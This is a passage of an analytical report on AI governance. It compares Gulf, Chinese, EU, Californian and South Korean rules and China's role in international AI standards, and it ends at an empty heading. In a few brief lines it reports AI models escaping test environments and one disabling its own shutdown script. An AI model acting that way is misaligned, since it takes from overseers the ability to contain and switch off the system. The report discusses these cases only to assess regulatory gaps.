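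The Gulf states practise "soft regulation", relying on strategies and ethical principles more than on binding rules. Their principles are close to those behind the EU's AI Act, but the Act sets specific legal duties for high-risk systems, while the Gulf strategies give general advice about all AI.

Albous and colleagues acknowledge that documents don't always show what officials do in practice. The study is also inconsistent about Bahrain, listing its strategy as one of the six but elsewhere describing the country as lacking a comprehensive one. Neither problem much weakens the main finding. Events since the study ended in January 2025 fit that finding fairly well for private companies and less well for government.

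### The UAE's rules for companies

In June 2024 the UAE published a Charter for the Development and Use of AI, which sets out twelve principles, according to Crowell & Moring's *The Middle East's Big Bet on Artificial Intelligence and Data Security* (2025). The charter followed ethics guidelines from December 2022. Developers face no penalty for ignoring either document, and compliance with a principle such as "peaceful coexistence with AI" would be hard to measure.

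The UAE's federal data-protection law of 2021 binds private companies. A developer that trains a model on its customers' messages is processing personal data, so it needs a lawful reason, such as consent, and has to protect the data. But by mid-2025 the cabinet had not issued the regulations that would fill in the details.

In June 2026 the UAE government moved the office that enforces this law into a new Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data. The authority will also develop AI legislation, coordinate the government's use of AI and increase the sector's contribution to the economy (Ata, 2026, *New federal body to lead UAE's AI and digital government agenda*). It therefore both promotes AI and polices AI's use of personal data, as does the Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA).

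The financial zones in Dubai and Abu Dhabi use English common law and have their own data rules. Crowell & Moring find that regulators in such zones typically enforce those rules more strictly than the authorities outside. Under Regulation 10, the Dubai zone's 2023 rule on autonomous systems, a company that uses AI to process personal data, such as a fund manager with a chatbot, must tell the people affected, and high-risk uses must meet extra conditions. A shop just outside the zone has only the federal law to consider. The Abu Dhabi zone's general data-protection regulations allow fines of up to $28 million.

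Banks get the most detailed advice. In February, the UAE's central bank announced a guidance note on AI for the financial institutions it licenses (CBUAE, 2026). Banks should not use AI for manipulative sales, and they remain responsible when the AI comes from an outside vendor, according to Gulf News' *8 ways new AI rules will change how you bank*. Pinsent Masons' *UAE Central Bank publishes responsible AI guidance for financial sector* describes the principles as non-binding, though they establish what the regulator expects. Hadef & Partners' *AI in Banking & Finance in the UAE* (2026) also describes the note as not legally binding, but says it changes a good deal for boards and senior managers.

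Banks in Singapore are in a similar position, since the financial regulator's AI guidelines there are not law either. The UAE central bank also has firmer rules. Rasheed (2026), in *UAE Central Bank Redraws Operational Risk Management Rules for Financial Sector*, reports new rules from September that include four-hour reporting of major disruptions, cyber tests and tougher penalties. They are not specific to AI, but a bank whose AI agent brought down its payment system would presumably have to report it within four hours.

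### AI inside the UAE government

In April 2025 the UAE also approved an AI system to help draft legislation. It expects the system to speed up law-making by as much as 70%, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE puts AI transformation at the heart of government*, but nobody has yet shown that the system achieves this.

The UAE made an AI system an advisory member of the cabinet, the Ministerial Development Council and the boards of federal bodies from January 2026, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces changes in the UAE Government*. Abu Dhabi Media Office's *National Artificial Intelligence System* lists it as a member of all federal, ministerial and government company boards. In April 2026 the ministerial council became the AI and Development Council. Federal bodies submit their draft legislation to the council, which makes recommendations to the cabinet, according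 to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council to AI and Development Council*.

AI could therefore help write a bill and advise both the council that reviews it and the ministers who approve it. If the systems miss the same kinds of errors, a mistake could pass through all three stages unless someone checks the text independently.

The UAE's decree-law of 8 December 2026 puts legal limits on how federal bodies use AI. It also lets them use AI in their work without changing the separate law that governs each of them. *UAE issues landmark law regulating AI use in federal entities* (Al Amir, 2026) reports that AI may not exercise powers that depend on an official's discretion. AI can still analyse a case and recommend an outcome. The National's *UAE issues new rules for AI use in federal government* (2026) adds that people must review decisions, recommendations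 and procedures that AI generates.

A ministry that uses AI to process applications for a professional licence, for example, must classify the system's risks before using it and again while it is running. The system can check an applicant's documents and recommend a refusal, but an official has to decide any point that the law leaves to the ministry's judgment. The ministry must tell the applicant if AI played a substantive part, and the applicant keeps the usual rights to object and ask for a review.

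The cabinet still has to issue general regulations under the law. Until it does, it is unclear whether an official who approves every recommendation within seconds would count as providing human oversight.

According to the published accounts, the decree-law places no direct duties on private developers, but it will probably affect those that supply ministries. A ministry that has to classify a system's risks needs information that perhaps only its developer has.

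### Saudi Arabia

The 2021 Saudi data-protection law, amended in 2023, is the strongest general rule that a developer faces in the kingdom. SDAIA enforces it and can fine violators up to 5 million riyals (about $1.3 million), or double that for a repeat offence. Disclosing sensitive data to harm someone or for personal gain can bring up to two years in prison, a fine of up to 3 million riyals, or both. These fines are large enough to hurt a start-up but would have little effect on a company that trains frontier models.

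The law also requires companies to store personal data inside the kingdom and lets them transfer it abroad only under certain conditions, according to Crowell & Moring. This affects a foreign chatbot whose servers are all in another country. The amended law lets a company process non-sensitive data without consent if it has a "legitimate interest", but Crowell & Moring report that there were no specific guidelines on how to apply this as of September 2025. A company that wanted to train a model on old customer-service chats would have to judge for itself whether it had such an interest.

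SDAIA has written far more guidance than law. One of its advisers counted more than 12 tools for governing AI, according to Al Eqtisadiah's *السعودية تطور أكثر من 12 أداة للحوكمة وتنظيم الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). The best known are the ethics principles, which SDAIA's spokesman dates to 2022 and Crowell & Moring to September 2023, possibly because one date is for an early version and the other for the final one. The seven principles range from fairness and data privacy to respect for customs and beliefs, as Al Eqtisadiah reported in September 2026. SDAIA's January 2024 guidelines on generative AI are also non-binding.

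The newest document is Saudi Arabia's National AI Risk Management Framework of 14 July 2026. It is meant "to guide government and private entities", according to Arab News' *Kingdom launches framework for responsible AI adoption* (2026), and the Saudi news site Akhbaar 24 calls it a guidance reference. *Saudi Arabia strengthens AI governance with unified risk framework* (Elshaeri, 2026) describes a single four-step method for identifying, assessing, treating and monitoring risks.

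A hospital buying a system to sort emergency patients, for example, could follow the method like this. It would identify the risk that the system sends a heart-attack patient to the back of the queue, then assess how severe and how likely that is. To treat the risk, it might have a nurse confirm every low-priority rating. It would then monitor how often nurses disagreed with the system. These steps are sensible, but the framework is only guidance and does not legally require them.

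At a UNESCO forum in Riyadh in September, Abdullah Al-Ghamdi, president of the Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA), warned that letting AI make consequential decisions without enough oversight would be risky, and said the aim was not to slow innovation. Riyadh also hosts a UNESCO-sponsored centre on AI ethics.

### Qatar, Bahrain, Oman and Kuwait

Qatar probably has the firmest AI-specific rule for companies in the Gulf. In 2024 its central bank issued mandatory guidelines that require financial firms to set up AI governance and get the bank's approval before using any high-risk system. Like China's filing duty, this involves a regulator before launch, but it covers only finance. Outside finance, Qatar has a data-protection law from 2016 and guidelines on using AI securely.

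Bahrain's strategy is unusually direct about human control, stating that people "should always be in control of AI systems and their use". In 2024, members of the appointed upper house proposed an AI law with fines and prison terms, but it has not become law.

Oman has the 2022 data-protection decree and a strategy that Albous and colleagues say lacks clear responsibilities and measurable goals. Kuwait's 2024 privacy regulation covers only telecoms and IT service providers and excludes government-held data.

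### Is it ethicswashing?

Dima Toukan, a development researcher, accepts that flexible guidance can help innovation, but warns in *The Gulf's AI Rise and the Risk of Entrenching Authoritarianism* (2025) that governments may use non-binding ethics documents for show. She points out that governments lead most AI development and use in the Gulf and have a record of using technology for surveillance and for repressing critics abroad. She also expects little pressure from the United States, whose AI partnerships in the region come only with commercial-grade security safeguards.

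Companies must follow the Qatari central bank's approval rule, the data laws, and the UAE's rules on operational risk. Government purchasing could matter even more. The UAE government aims to use AI agents in half of its sectors and operations within two years, and a customer that large can set contract conditions that companies would not want to refuse. The December decree-law gives federal bodies a legal reason to ask suppliers for evidence. But contract terms are usually private, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a ministry asked for safety tests.

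The reply is much weaker on surveillance. Kuwait's regulation does not cover the government's own data, and the UAE's data law exempts government bodies, including the security services. The December decree-law covers federal bodies, but its main protections depend on someone receiving an official decision. An applicant who loses a licence learns that AI was involved and can appeal, but a journalist whose phone or face the police are tracking receives no decision to challenge.

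Non-binding rules such as SDAIA's risk framework, which is not presented as law, are not ethicswashing in themselves. The charge is fairer when officials cite such documents as proof that the region governs AI well. In September, Al Eqtisadiah quoted SDAIA's spokesman describing Saudi Arabia as a main partner in developing frameworks for AI ethics and governance. Saudi Arabia may be a main partner in writing these frameworks, but there are few recorded domestic examples of a company having to change an AI product because of them.

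### The five questions applied

| Instrument | Who must follow it | Binding? | Measurable? | Outside check? | Penalty applied? | Severe harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE charter and ethics guidelines | Nobody | No | Barely | No | No | In general terms |
| UAE decree-law on government AI | Federal bodies | Yes | Partly | Unclear until regulations appear | Too new | No |
| Dubai zone's Regulation 10 | Firms in the zone that use AI on personal data | Yes | Partly | Yes, the zone's regulator | None known over AI | No |
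| UAE central bank guidance | Licensed financial firms, as an expectation | No | Partly | Through supervision | None known | No |
| Qatar central bank guidelines | Financial firms | Yes | Yes, for prior approval | Yes | None known | Only harm to finance |
| Saudi data-protection law | Organisations that process personal data | Yes | Mostly | Yes, SDAIA | None known against an AI developer | No |
| Saudi risk framework | Nobody | No | Partly | No | No | Only if the user identifies it |

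The rules that do best on the first three questions come from central banks and data regulators, which already had legal powers and inspectors before they dealt with AI. The documents that governments promote most heavily do worst. The evidence on penalties is weak because regulators may never publish a warning to a bank.

### What is missing for frontier models

Suppose the developer of Lantern, the fictional Chinese chatbot, opened a laboratory in Abu Dhabi and trained a model that could find and exploit flaws in power-grid software. The laboratory would have to protect any personal data in the training set, but none of the instruments in the table would require it to tell the government about the model, test it for dangerous abilities, let an outside expert examine it, or delay its release. If the model broke out of a test environment, as several have in 2026, the laboratory would have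 no AI-specific duty to report the escape.

The closest thing to a Gulf document on frontier risk is *Frontier and agentic AI* (2026) by the DFSA, the Dubai zone's financial services regulator. It covers multi-step attacks by AI systems, firms' dependence on the same suppliers, and agents that act with delegated authority. But it states that its suggestions "do not create, change, or signal supervisory requirements". It is also about how banks can withstand such attacks, and the regulator has no authority over the models' developers.

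This gap matters more in the Gulf than in most countries with small AI industries. The UAE has developed its own language model, Jais, and in May 2025 the White House said it would give the country access to hundreds of thousands of advanced chips for a campus in Abu Dhabi. For now, the strictest conditions on the chips come from American export licences, which mainly concern security.

Gulf governments could tell the region's leading AI companies to test every powerful model before release, without passing a law. They back these companies, which include G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia. Such an instruction could take effect in days, but nobody outside the companies would be able to check whether they had followed it.

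## Does issuing rules quickly make them weaker?

Speed alone does not seem to weaken a rule. Chinese regulators check and enforce the generative AI rules that took them 126 days, while the European Union has postponed the main duties in a law that took more than three years. But governments choose which subjects to move fast on, and none has yet quickly imposed a costly rule against severe harm.

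### The argument that speed weakens rules

In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues that China's generative AI rules offer the public little protection and mainly signalled that Beijing wanted the industry to grow. A law can send that signal without being enforced, because passing it shows which side won the argument inside the government and gives ministries, cities and companies a common direction. Companies could also reasonably take the regulators' removal of the fines and the three-month deadline from the 2023 draft as a promise of tolerance.

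A fast procedure also gives outsiders less time to find faults. The public had about a month to comment on the generative AI draft. In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment disputes that the rules are handed down from above. He describes a process with many participants, in which top leaders sometimes give general guidance but have not been the key players.

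Longer consultation doesn't reliably produce stricter rules. Comments helped to soften the Chinese draft, and they did the same to the EU's AI Act two years after it entered into force. The Act had obliged companies to ensure that their staff understood AI. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, reduces this to a duty to take measures to support that understanding. Chinese regulators had softened the draft's duty on training data in much the same way. China's consultations do lack independent consumer and civil-liberties groups, which have little room to organise there.

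A related objection is that no independent body can expose a bad rule. Zhang describes Chinese courts and agencies as accountable to the leadership, so they follow its current priorities. In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court held that copyright could protect a picture made with Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and the presiding judge said that such protection would encourage people to use AI. Zhang expects the government to act forcefully once an AI danger is obvious, but perhaps too late to reverse the damage easily, as happened with Covid-19 and the property market.

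The most serious objection is that Chinese courts are not independent, but that reflects China's political system and has little to do with speed. Even if the National People's Congress spent five years on an AI law, the courts applying it would be no more independent.

The regulator may also want the industry to succeed. Besides regulating AI, the Chinese state makes industrial policy, invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products. *China's AI Policies*, a draft report by Jernite, Chen and colleagues, describes a national AI fund that anchors investment rounds in model developers. The new UAE authority and Saudi Arabia's SDAIA have similarly mixed duties.

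South Korea, where an elected legislature passed the AI law, also has a conflict of interest between promoting AI and regulating it. The US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* describes the law as a mixture of industrial promotion and baseline duties. *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar no bite*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that the government renamed the main oversight body from the "National AI Committee" to the "National AI Strategy Committee". The conflict is probably sharper in China, where the state owns shares in some of the companies, but slow rule-makers have it too.

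Finally, Chinese regulators often enforce in bursts. After years of leniency, they punished the big internet companies between 2020 and 2022 at a speed that Zhang calls unprecedented, which alarmed investors. Such campaigns work reasonably well against things that officials can count and delete, such as unlabelled videos, but poorly against severe risks, because a model that can help with a cyberattack is just as dangerous after the campaign ends. The filing system, by contrast, applies to new services all year round.

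### The argument for moving quickly

Chinese officials call their method *xiao, kuai, ling*, or "small, fast, flexible". Sheehan (2026) explains in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* that regulators issue a narrow rule, see how it works and refine its tools in the next one. For example, regulators first required registration for recommendation algorithms, then for generative AI. By 2025, according to Chambers, organisations that store the facial data of more than 100,000 people also had to register with the local cyberspace authorities.

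Officials also learn. Sheehan reports that they had only a crude understanding of the technology when they began meeting companies about algorithms in 2022. Years of designing tests and reviewing results have made enforcement "more streamlined and reasonable". *Artificial Intelligence "Law(s)" in China* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes similar learning by regulators of self-driving cars and financial AI, where local pilots led to national standards.

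A strong state can also make credible threats before it has detailed rules. Zhang writes that in April 2018 Chinese app stores temporarily removed Toutiao, ByteDance's news app, for circulating inappropriate content. The authorities then made ByteDance add human oversight to its algorithms. By February 2023, two months before the draft rules on generative AI appeared, the authorities had told Tencent and Ant Group not to offer ChatGPT on their platforms.

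Companies act as if the rules matter, writing thousands of test questions and waiting for approval before launching. Sceptics argue that if the Party can punish a company without a rule, it can also disregard its own rules, making them "meaningless pieces of paper". Sheehan rejects this argument on the grounds that people who make it rarely examine the content of the rules or how officials make them.

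Frequent revision helps only up to a point, however, because regulators improve at what they practise, and Chinese regulators have mostly practised testing content. After several years of meetings with AI companies, they have not yet added a test for dangerous capabilities to the filing process.

### What Zhang and Sheehan disagree about

Zhang and Sheehan both think China's AI industry has done well under these rules. Zhang attributes this to the rules being lenient, while Sheehan argues that companies can compete under demanding ones. The industry's success fits both views, so it can't show whether the rules are lenient or demanding.

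Evidence about delays is more useful but mixed. Zhang notes that 11 companies, including Baidu and SenseTime, had permission to launch by 31 August 2023, about two weeks after the rules took effect. Sheehan reports that some companies waited several months and others gave up on generative AI in favour of industrial uses. The rules probably put little burden on large, well-prepared companies and a good deal more on smaller ones.

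The two also wrote at different times. In April 2024, Zhang wrote that no authority had used the AI rules to hold a company responsible for an infringement. Regulators have since penalised several companies, including ByteDance, and widened the range of issues they address. Sheehan lists labelling, psychological harm and AI-related job losses among the newer concerns. According to a University of Cologne blog, the 2026 rules on AI companions treat emotional dependence as a separate risk.

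Zhang's criticism is still accurate on severe harm. Zhang also worries that the exemption for internal and business uses leaves too much activity unregulated. By Baidu founder Robin Li's count, China had 238 large language models in January 2024, of which only about 40 had regulatory approval.

### The European Union

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. The process took 1,198 days. The median for the five finished Chinese rules, all much narrower in scope, was 200 days.

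The Act's heaviest duties did not apply when it entered into force. They cover "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amending regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts and toys. The duties for stand-alone systems will apply 2,416 days, or more than six and a half years, after the Act was proposed.

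The EU says it postponed the duties because the technical standards were late and member states were slow to set up their supervisory authorities. Its long deliberation had produced duties that nobody was ready to apply. Systems already on sale by the new dates are also exempt until the developer significantly changes their design, so a company has some reason to launch early and leave the design alone.

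Other parts of the Act are on schedule. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the bans on certain practices and the duties on general-purpose models still apply. Developers of the most capable of these models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

The EU was also quick to postpone the high-risk duties. The Commission proposed the change on 19 November 2025, and it became law on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties would have applied. The process took 250 days, less time than China took over its rules on synthetic media or on labelling. During the negotiations, the Parliament and the member states added a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. So the EU can write a new prohibition within months when its institutions agree.

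### California and South Korea

California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI developers, was introduced in January 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It took about as long as China's labelling rules, although it followed a broader bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, such as mass deaths from a biological weapon. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, and the law protects employees who report dangers.

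However, the state does not set a pass mark or approve models before release. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told The New York Times, in *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules*, that the law requires "quite different" testing of OpenAI and Alibaba before release. OpenAI must disclose how it handles the worst risks but largely decides for itself what is acceptable, while Alibaba must pass a test that mostly covers content.

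A disclosure law also depends on people reading what developers disclose. If a developer breaks its published plan, a journalist, researcher or employee may notice and complain, which gives the attorney general a lead to investigate. The same law would accomplish much less in a country where those people could not speak freely.

South Korea's legislature passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, after the ruling and opposition parties reached an agreement, according to MLex's *South Korea's landmark AI law to go into full force as planned* (2026). The act took effect on 22 January 2026. Jie's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (2026) reports that South Korea was the first country to formally establish safety requirements for high-performance AI. Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* explains that these requirements are separate from the duties on "high-impact" uses,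 so one system can fall under both.

South Korea's AI law has little force for now. The science ministry is allowing at least a year's grace on both investigations and fines (Yoo 2026, *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law*). Chambers and Partners expects exceptions only in unusual circumstances (*Recent Regulatory Trends in AI Industry*). AlgeriaTech maintains that only the fines are on hold, but the other two accounts are more specific about what the ministry announced. IAPP quotes official documents in which the ministry says it wants an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". Even after the grace period, the maximum fine will be 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which is negligible for a frontier developer.

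Amazon's cloud business has presented this first year, which favours guidance over punishment, as an example for other countries (Shim, 2026, *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*). Some Korean legislators are less satisfied. An (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counted nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August. One, from an opposition member, would let the state designate and manage models that threaten national security or public safety, because its sponsors consider the present safeguards inadequate. Another would exempt simple editing, such as colour correction, from labelling.

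### All the cases in one table

The table applies the five questions to the main rules in each place. The second column gives the time from the first public proposal until the duties apply, unless otherwise noted.

| Rule | Time taken | Binding? | Measurable? | Outside check? | Penalty applied? | Severe harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: generative AI filing | 126 days | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for skipping the assessment | Slightly |
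| China: AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Guidance only | No | Barely | No | No | Yes |
| Singapore: agent framework | Guidance only | No | Partly | No | No | Barely |
| Singapore: financial regulator's AI guidelines | Almost three years | As a supervisory expectation | Partly | Yes, through supervision | Too early | Only harm to finance |
| Qatar: central bank approval of high-risk AI | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | None known | Only harm to finance |
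| Saudi Arabia: AI risk framework | Guidance only | No | Partly | No | No | Only if the user identifies it |
| EU: high-risk systems | 2,416 days or more | From December 2027 | Partly, as standards are late | Planned | Not yet possible | Partly |
| EU: most capable general-purpose models | 1,564 days | Yes | Partly | Yes, the AI Office | None known | Yes |
| California: SB 53 | Just under a year | Yes | Partly | Weak, as the state tests nothing | Unclear | Yes |
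| South Korea: high-performance AI | 13 months after the vote | Yes | Partly | Mostly suspended | No, fines suspended | Yes |

No rule gets a clear yes in all five columns. China's filing system, which took 126 days, and the EU's duties on the most capable models, which took 1,564, come closest. Ten rules are too few to measure the effect of speed, but if haste were the main cause of weakness, the EU's duties would be much stronger than China's filing system.

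Singapore's financial regulator is taking longer over its guidelines than IMDA took over its voluntary advice, and the guidelines are firmer. This is the best case for the view that slowness makes rules firmer, but the firmness probably caused the delay, because the regulator expects banks to comply and they need time to prepare.

### What explains substance better than speed

Legal force makes rules stronger, but a government can pass a law and then suspend most of its effect, as South Korea did with its AI Basic Act. Singapore's financial guidelines have no legal force, yet banks will find them harder to ignore than Korean developers currently find the Act.

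State capacity explains the strength of a rule better than drafting speed does. A government needs people who can inspect a system and an agreed way to test it. The EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems because it lacked both. Chinese regulators could rely on provincial offices that had supervised websites for years, and Gulf central banks already supervised the companies they wrote AI rules for.

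China has laboratories that can test AI for dangerous abilities, but its filing system doesn't test for them, so capacity alone doesn't determine what inspectors look for. Political priorities explain China's case better. The Party cares intensely about public speech, so regulators built the testing system around it. When leaders began to worry about fake content and lonely teenagers, regulators issued rules on labelling and AI companions.

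The same explanation fits the slower governments. The EU and California passed laws addressing catastrophic risk because enough of their legislators cared about it, and South Korea's ministry suspended enforcement because it cared more about growth. Capacity and priority also reinforce each other, since a government hires inspectors for the problems it takes seriously.

### Do governments move fast only where it is easy?

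Comparisons of fast and slow rules are seriously flawed because governments choose which subjects to regulate quickly. If they hurry only when a rule imposes little burden or protects the state, fast rules will look weak on severe harm even if speed does not weaken them.

Much of the evidence fits the idea that rules issued quickly are weaker. China's quickest rule extended existing speech controls to a new product, and regulators dropped its most expensive clauses before issuing it. Zhang observed in 2024 that job losses, discrimination and privacy breaches had not yet become significant threats to stability, so the government had less reason to regulate them strictly. The pattern also appears in democracies. The EU moved fastest when it was relieving companies of duties, and California's law mostly requires developers to publish the kind of plans that several had already promised to write.

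China's rules on AI labelling and AI companions are partial exceptions. They cost companies money and protect ordinary users, although the Party also has its own interest in limiting fakes and social isolation.

The day counts also leave out rules that governments never drafted. China still has no binding rule on loss of control, so it is slow on the subject where a quick rule might matter most. To separate the effect of speed from the effect of which rules governments choose to issue, a researcher would need a rule that was fast, expensive for developers and aimed at severe harm, such as a compulsory test for help with biological weapons that a ministry issued within a few months. None of the governments compared here has written one.

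## How do Chinese and Singaporean rules reach other countries?

Chinese and Singaporean rules reach other countries mostly as voluntary documents. China leads dozens of international AI standards, but few seem to concern safety, and the country leading a project cannot dictate the text. The clearest case of direct copying is a regional guide that Singapore's neighbours based on its framework. Vietnam and Kazakhstan have passed AI laws that look more European than Chinese.

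### How countries agree on a standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) each have one national standards body per country as members. They write most of their general AI standards in a joint subcommittee called SC 42. Countries that take an active part in a committee are called participating members and must vote on its drafts. The table gives the main stages of developing a standard under ISO/IEC's 2026 directives.

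| Stage | What happens | What it takes to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | A national body or a committee suggests a topic, names a project leader and supplies a draft or outline | Two-thirds of participating members that vote, and experts from at least four or five of them |
| Preparation | The project leader and the experts write a working draft | Consensus in the working group |
| Committee draft | National bodies comment, usually for eight weeks | Consensus, as judged by the committee's chair |
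| Enquiry | All national bodies vote over 12 weeks | Two-thirds of participating members in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Publication | ISO and IEC publish the text, after another vote if it has changed technically | Each country decides whether to adopt it |

Suppose 30 participating members and ten other countries vote at the enquiry stage, not counting abstentions. The draft passes only if at least 20 of the 30 vote for it and no more than ten of the 40 vote against it. Eleven objections would stop it, even if the other 29 countries voted for it.

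Developing a full standard can take from 18 months to three years or longer, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2023). A committee that cannot settle every technical issue in time may instead publish a technical specification, a lighter document.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, gives governments a more direct role because they are members, alongside companies. Under its fast procedure, a study group agrees that a draft is mature, and members then normally have four weeks to comment, according to ITU's *About AAP*. Most ITU standards are approved this way, in two months on average. Standards with regulatory implications go through a slower procedure.

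A standard also remains voluntary after a national body adopts it. Chinese experts led the project that produced the ISO/IEC specification on the controllability of AI systems, and CSA, a Canadian standards organisation, has adopted it. Canadian companies don't have to follow it unless a law or contract requires them to.

### Where a government can influence the text

The best opportunity comes at the start, because whoever makes the proposal nominates the project leader and is expected to provide a first draft, or at least an outline. Other countries can rewrite that text, but they begin from the proposer's list of topics. The project leader normally leads the working group's discussions of the project.

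Convenors, who run the working groups, also matter. A committee appoints them for up to three years at a time and can reappoint them without limit. ISO and IEC require convenors to set aside their national position, and the experts whom countries nominate take part in a personal capacity. However, employers such as Alibaba or Google may still influence the engineers who take part. *Strategic technology competition revisited*, by Zhu, Sinkkonen and Mattlin, reports that China's government encourages companies to join these bodies and pays some of them for outstanding contributions.

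The Chinese state also coordinates its participation in international standards bodies. The Standardization Administration of China approves projects and represents the country at ISO and IEC, while the industry ministry represents it at the ITU, as Clingendael's *China's rise as a standards power* explains. Coordination helps China propose more projects and staff more meetings, but China still has only one vote.

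Under the directives, a few countries can't veto a committee draft by continuing to object to it. The chair has to hear them and try to resolve the dispute, but a patient project leader with broad support can outlast them.

### What the 78 standards are

On 24 November 2026 Sun Wei, an official at China's market regulator, announced that China had led the development of 78 international AI standards. According to People's Daily Online's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026), only 29 are foundational standards, covering areas such as data governance, human-computer interaction, security and trustworthiness. The other 49, or 63%, are for particular uses, including smart cities, manufacturing, logistics and water management.

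Not all of the 78 standards are finished. The Chinese wording in Wang (2026), *我国牵头制定78项人工智能国际标准*, is that China "leads the development" of these standards at ISO and IEC, which can describe a project at any stage. CCTV News reported two of Sun's examples from the same press conference. A standard on AI in running cities had only just been approved as a project, with experts from 16 countries, while the first part of a series on predicting when machines will need repair was already published. The regulator did not say how many of the 78 had been published.

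It did not say how many concern safety either. The best public list of Chinese-led work in the main AI subcommittee is in SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025), which a European observer wrote after a meeting in Beijing's standards community in December 2025. It names 11 projects:

| Subject | Published | In development |
|---|---|---|
| Control and risk | Controllability of automated AI systems | Risks in generative AI |
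| Data quality | Process framework for machine-learning data | None |
| Measuring performance | Tests of classification | A wider revision of the same document |
| Technical description and efficiency | Knowledge engineering, computing devices, computational approaches | Model descriptions, training efficiency, adding knowledge to pretrained models |

Two of the 11 are directly about control or risk, and data quality has some bearing on safety. The count was a year old when Sun spoke and leaves out other ISO and IEC committees, so the 78 probably include more than two safety standards. They can't include very many unless many of the industrial standards deal with safety, because the foundational standards total 29.

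The six published documents are two full international standards, two technical specifications and two technical reports. Technical reports describe a subject without setting requirements.

The specification on controllability, ISO/IEC (2024), is the most relevant to loss of control. It describes a framework for observing a system's state, transferring control of it, coping with uncertainty during the transfer, and checking that all this works. For example, if a self-driving lorry meets thick fog and has to hand over to its driver, its maker needs to know how long the handover takes, what the lorry does in the meantime and how the driver can tell who is in control. The framework is useful, but it assumes a system that cooperates, so it would help much less with a model that disables its own shutdown script, behaviour that TC260 reported in 2026.

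China also has many experts in the bodies that write international AI standards. CCTV News reported nearly 400 registered Chinese AI experts across ISO and IEC, with 155 registrations in SC 42, their joint AI subcommittee, covering every working group. According to SESEC, Chinese experts run SC 42's working groups on data and on computational approaches. A different working group, on trustworthiness, handles the generative AI risk project.

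### Leading a project without controlling it

The market regulator presents that risk project as the world's first proposal for an international standard on governing generative AI. It is the best case for judging how much leading a standards project matters.

The vote on the proposal ran from 29 October 2024 to 22 January 2025. The official form, ISO/IEC's *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (2024), lists Qing An, who has an Alibaba email address, as the proposed project leader. The formal proposer is SC 42, whose secretariat is the American National Standards Institute. So Chinese experts led the drafting, but the committee as a whole made the proposal.

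The first draft, ISO's *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems*, states that generated content should be "truthful and correct" and should align with "mainstream social values", which resembles the wording of Chinese rules. China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms tell companies to uphold mainstream values, and the first draft of its generative AI rules required true and accurate output. The project leader's background makes borrowing plausible, but no drafting record confirms it.

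Other passages in the Chinese-led draft evidently borrow from the US government. The draft warns of "obscene, degrading, and/or abusive content", the exact name of a risk category in the Generative AI Profile that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in July 2024, three months before the proposal. It also shares NIST's concern with "emotional entanglement" between people and AI systems.

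This draft goes further than China's filing tests on severe risk, covering models that behave differently when unsupervised and easier access to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge. But it is guidance, and only a first draft. ISO/IEC records show that it had reached the committee-draft stage by 8 May 2026, and ISO lists it as still under development. National bodies can ask for changes at that stage. If the phrase "mainstream social values" remains after their comments, that would be better evidence of Chinese influence than any count of projects.

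China may not use the finished international standard at home. At the December 2025 meeting, experts discussed a Chinese standard on the same subject. Its main drafters, from Alibaba Cloud, also work on the international one. SESEC reports that they borrowed the ISO framework but expected to change the technical content so much that the Chinese standard would not count as an adoption. Many of the Chinese experts wanted to publish it before ISO finished its own.

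International standards also influence Chinese ones. An October 2025 Chinese standard on assessing risk management drew on an earlier ISO/IEC document. Across all fields, China had converted 88.9% of international standards into domestic ones by the end of 2025, according to The Star's *China's international standards conversion at 88.9%* (2026). Zhu and colleagues warn that such figures mean little, because officials can easily stretch the definition of alignment with international standards.

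The People's Daily report *我国已牵头制定78项人工智能国际标准* (2026) states that the EU has adopted a Chinese-led data-quality standard as an important basis for assessing whether AI complies with EU rules. This official claim needs more evidence, because the report cites no EU decision. A standard creates a presumption that a product complies with the AI Act only once the European Commission has published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. European experts may well find the standard useful, but that would fall short of the adoption the report claims.

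### What independent studies find

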